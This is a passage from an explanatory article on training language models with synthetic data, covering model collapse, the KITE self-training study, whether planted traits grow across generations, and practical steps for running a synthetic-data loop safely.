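| Llama-3-8B | 43.5 | 44.6 | 43.9 | 45.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 57.2 | 58.5 | 57.6 | 59.2 |

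For all five models, five generations of Self-Instruct gave worse results than training on the human data alone. KITE beat that baseline on every model, by 0.7 to 1.0 points. When the loop ran for nine generations on Llama-3.2-3B, scores kept rising on every test, by smaller and smaller amounts.

These gains are small, and the published results are odd in places. On GPQA, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, KITE's lead over the best competing method never exceeds one question. The team says each score is an average of three runs, yet every MATH and GPQA score corresponds to a whole number of correct answers, which averages of three would rarely do. The scores of one competing method, ToEdit, also match those of the human-data models to two decimals in 16 of 20 cases. Separately trained models would hardly ever agree that closely, so the table may contain an error. The general pattern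 is safer to rely on than any single difference.

Targeting weak skills seems to matter most. On Llama-3-8B, KITE averaged 45.2. Without skill targeting it averaged 43.2, slightly below the untrained model. Removing the change to word probabilities lowered the average by only 0.3 points. The team did not measure the skills again after KITE, so it has not shown directly that the weak skills recovered. The model writes its own questions but GPT-5 mini answers them, which the team acknowledges brings in outside knowledge. A loop without the outside checker could do much worse.

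### Whether habits grow stronger

Repeatedly training a model on its own output could also amplify habits, such as flattery or writing often about lighthouse keepers. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving models a trait, such as superstitious optimism, and training each new copy on the previous copy's output. When every generation started again from the original model, the trait usually faded or stayed level. It grew markedly in only 12 of 270 trials with free-form documents.

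Most of the growth that did occur came with tiny datasets and was fragile. With 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 generated ones per generation, one model became increasingly superstitious until it replied almost entirely in emojis. With 26 seeds, the trait nearly vanished by the sixth generation. Another trait, a mystical and emotional tone, stayed roughly level with larger samples of 250 or 1,000 generated examples.

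Traits grew reliably under one kind of training, in which the model learns to prefer its predecessor's answers to the original model's and each generation continues from the previous one's weights. Restarting each generation from the original model mostly removed the effect. These were planted traits in models of up to 32 billion parameters, and another model scored the traits, so subtler artefacts might behave differently. Even so, restarting takes little extra effort, and KITE did it too.

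### One generation from a stronger model

Most seed expansion uses a stronger outside model and stops after one generation, so it doesn't train a model repeatedly on its own output. Rare content can still go missing, but only once, and the builder can sample again from the unchanged generator.

The main risk in this setting is a weak generator. In *SeDi-Instruct* (2025), Llama-3-8B scored 56.5% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, after fine-tuning on Self-Instruct data with instructions from GPT-3.5, and 50.9% after fine-tuning on data with instructions from its own instruction-tuned version. The paper calls the drop model collapse, but the experiment shows only that a stronger generator wrote better data, because it covers a single generation and can't show a decline over several.

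A builder can train on several generations of model output without noticing. Public instruction datasets contain a great deal of model output, so seeds from them may already be one or two generations removed from anything a person wrote. The same happens when a company trains a new assistant on conversations with its old one.

### Running a loop safely

The seeds and all other real data should stay in the training set in every generation. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) summarizes earlier work as showing that collapse tends to occur when training lacks sufficient access to natural data. Keeping 175 seeds is not enough, because they make up only 0.3% of a set of 52,000. The synthetic share is so close to 1 that, in the strong-collapse formula, the error floor depends almost entirely on how wrong the synthetic answers are, so checking answers matters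 more than adding a few dozen seeds. New real data, such as users' requests, is also worth adding in every generation, because old data can preserve only what it already contained.

It helps to store each item's origin with it: whether a person or a model wrote it, which model and version, the prompt, the generation number and the parent example. The builder can then remove a bad generation, give real examples more weight, or find every question that descends from a faulty one. Shumailov and colleagues ask for this kind of tracking across the whole web, where it is hard, but within one project it takes a few extra columns.

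Using more than one generator lowers the risk that one model's gaps become permanent. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) argues that diversity protects populations of models against a steady narrowing of ideas. The benefit is limited because current models share many of the same ideas. Keeping the first generator in use alongside its successors is an easy way to start, because its range doesn't shrink.

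Finally, the builder should track rare categories from one generation to the next, using a large enough sample of the raw output before filtering. If rowing should make up 0.1% of the questions, finding none in a sample of 1,000 means little. In a sample of 6,000, the chance of finding none by luck is only about 0.25%, so a zero almost certainly means that the model has stopped writing about rowing. The builder can then add back the stored real examples or ask the first generator for more. The builder should also score each generation by skill, on real questions that never enter the loop, and compare it with a model trained only on the human data. If a new generation can't beat that model, its synthetic data isn't helping.
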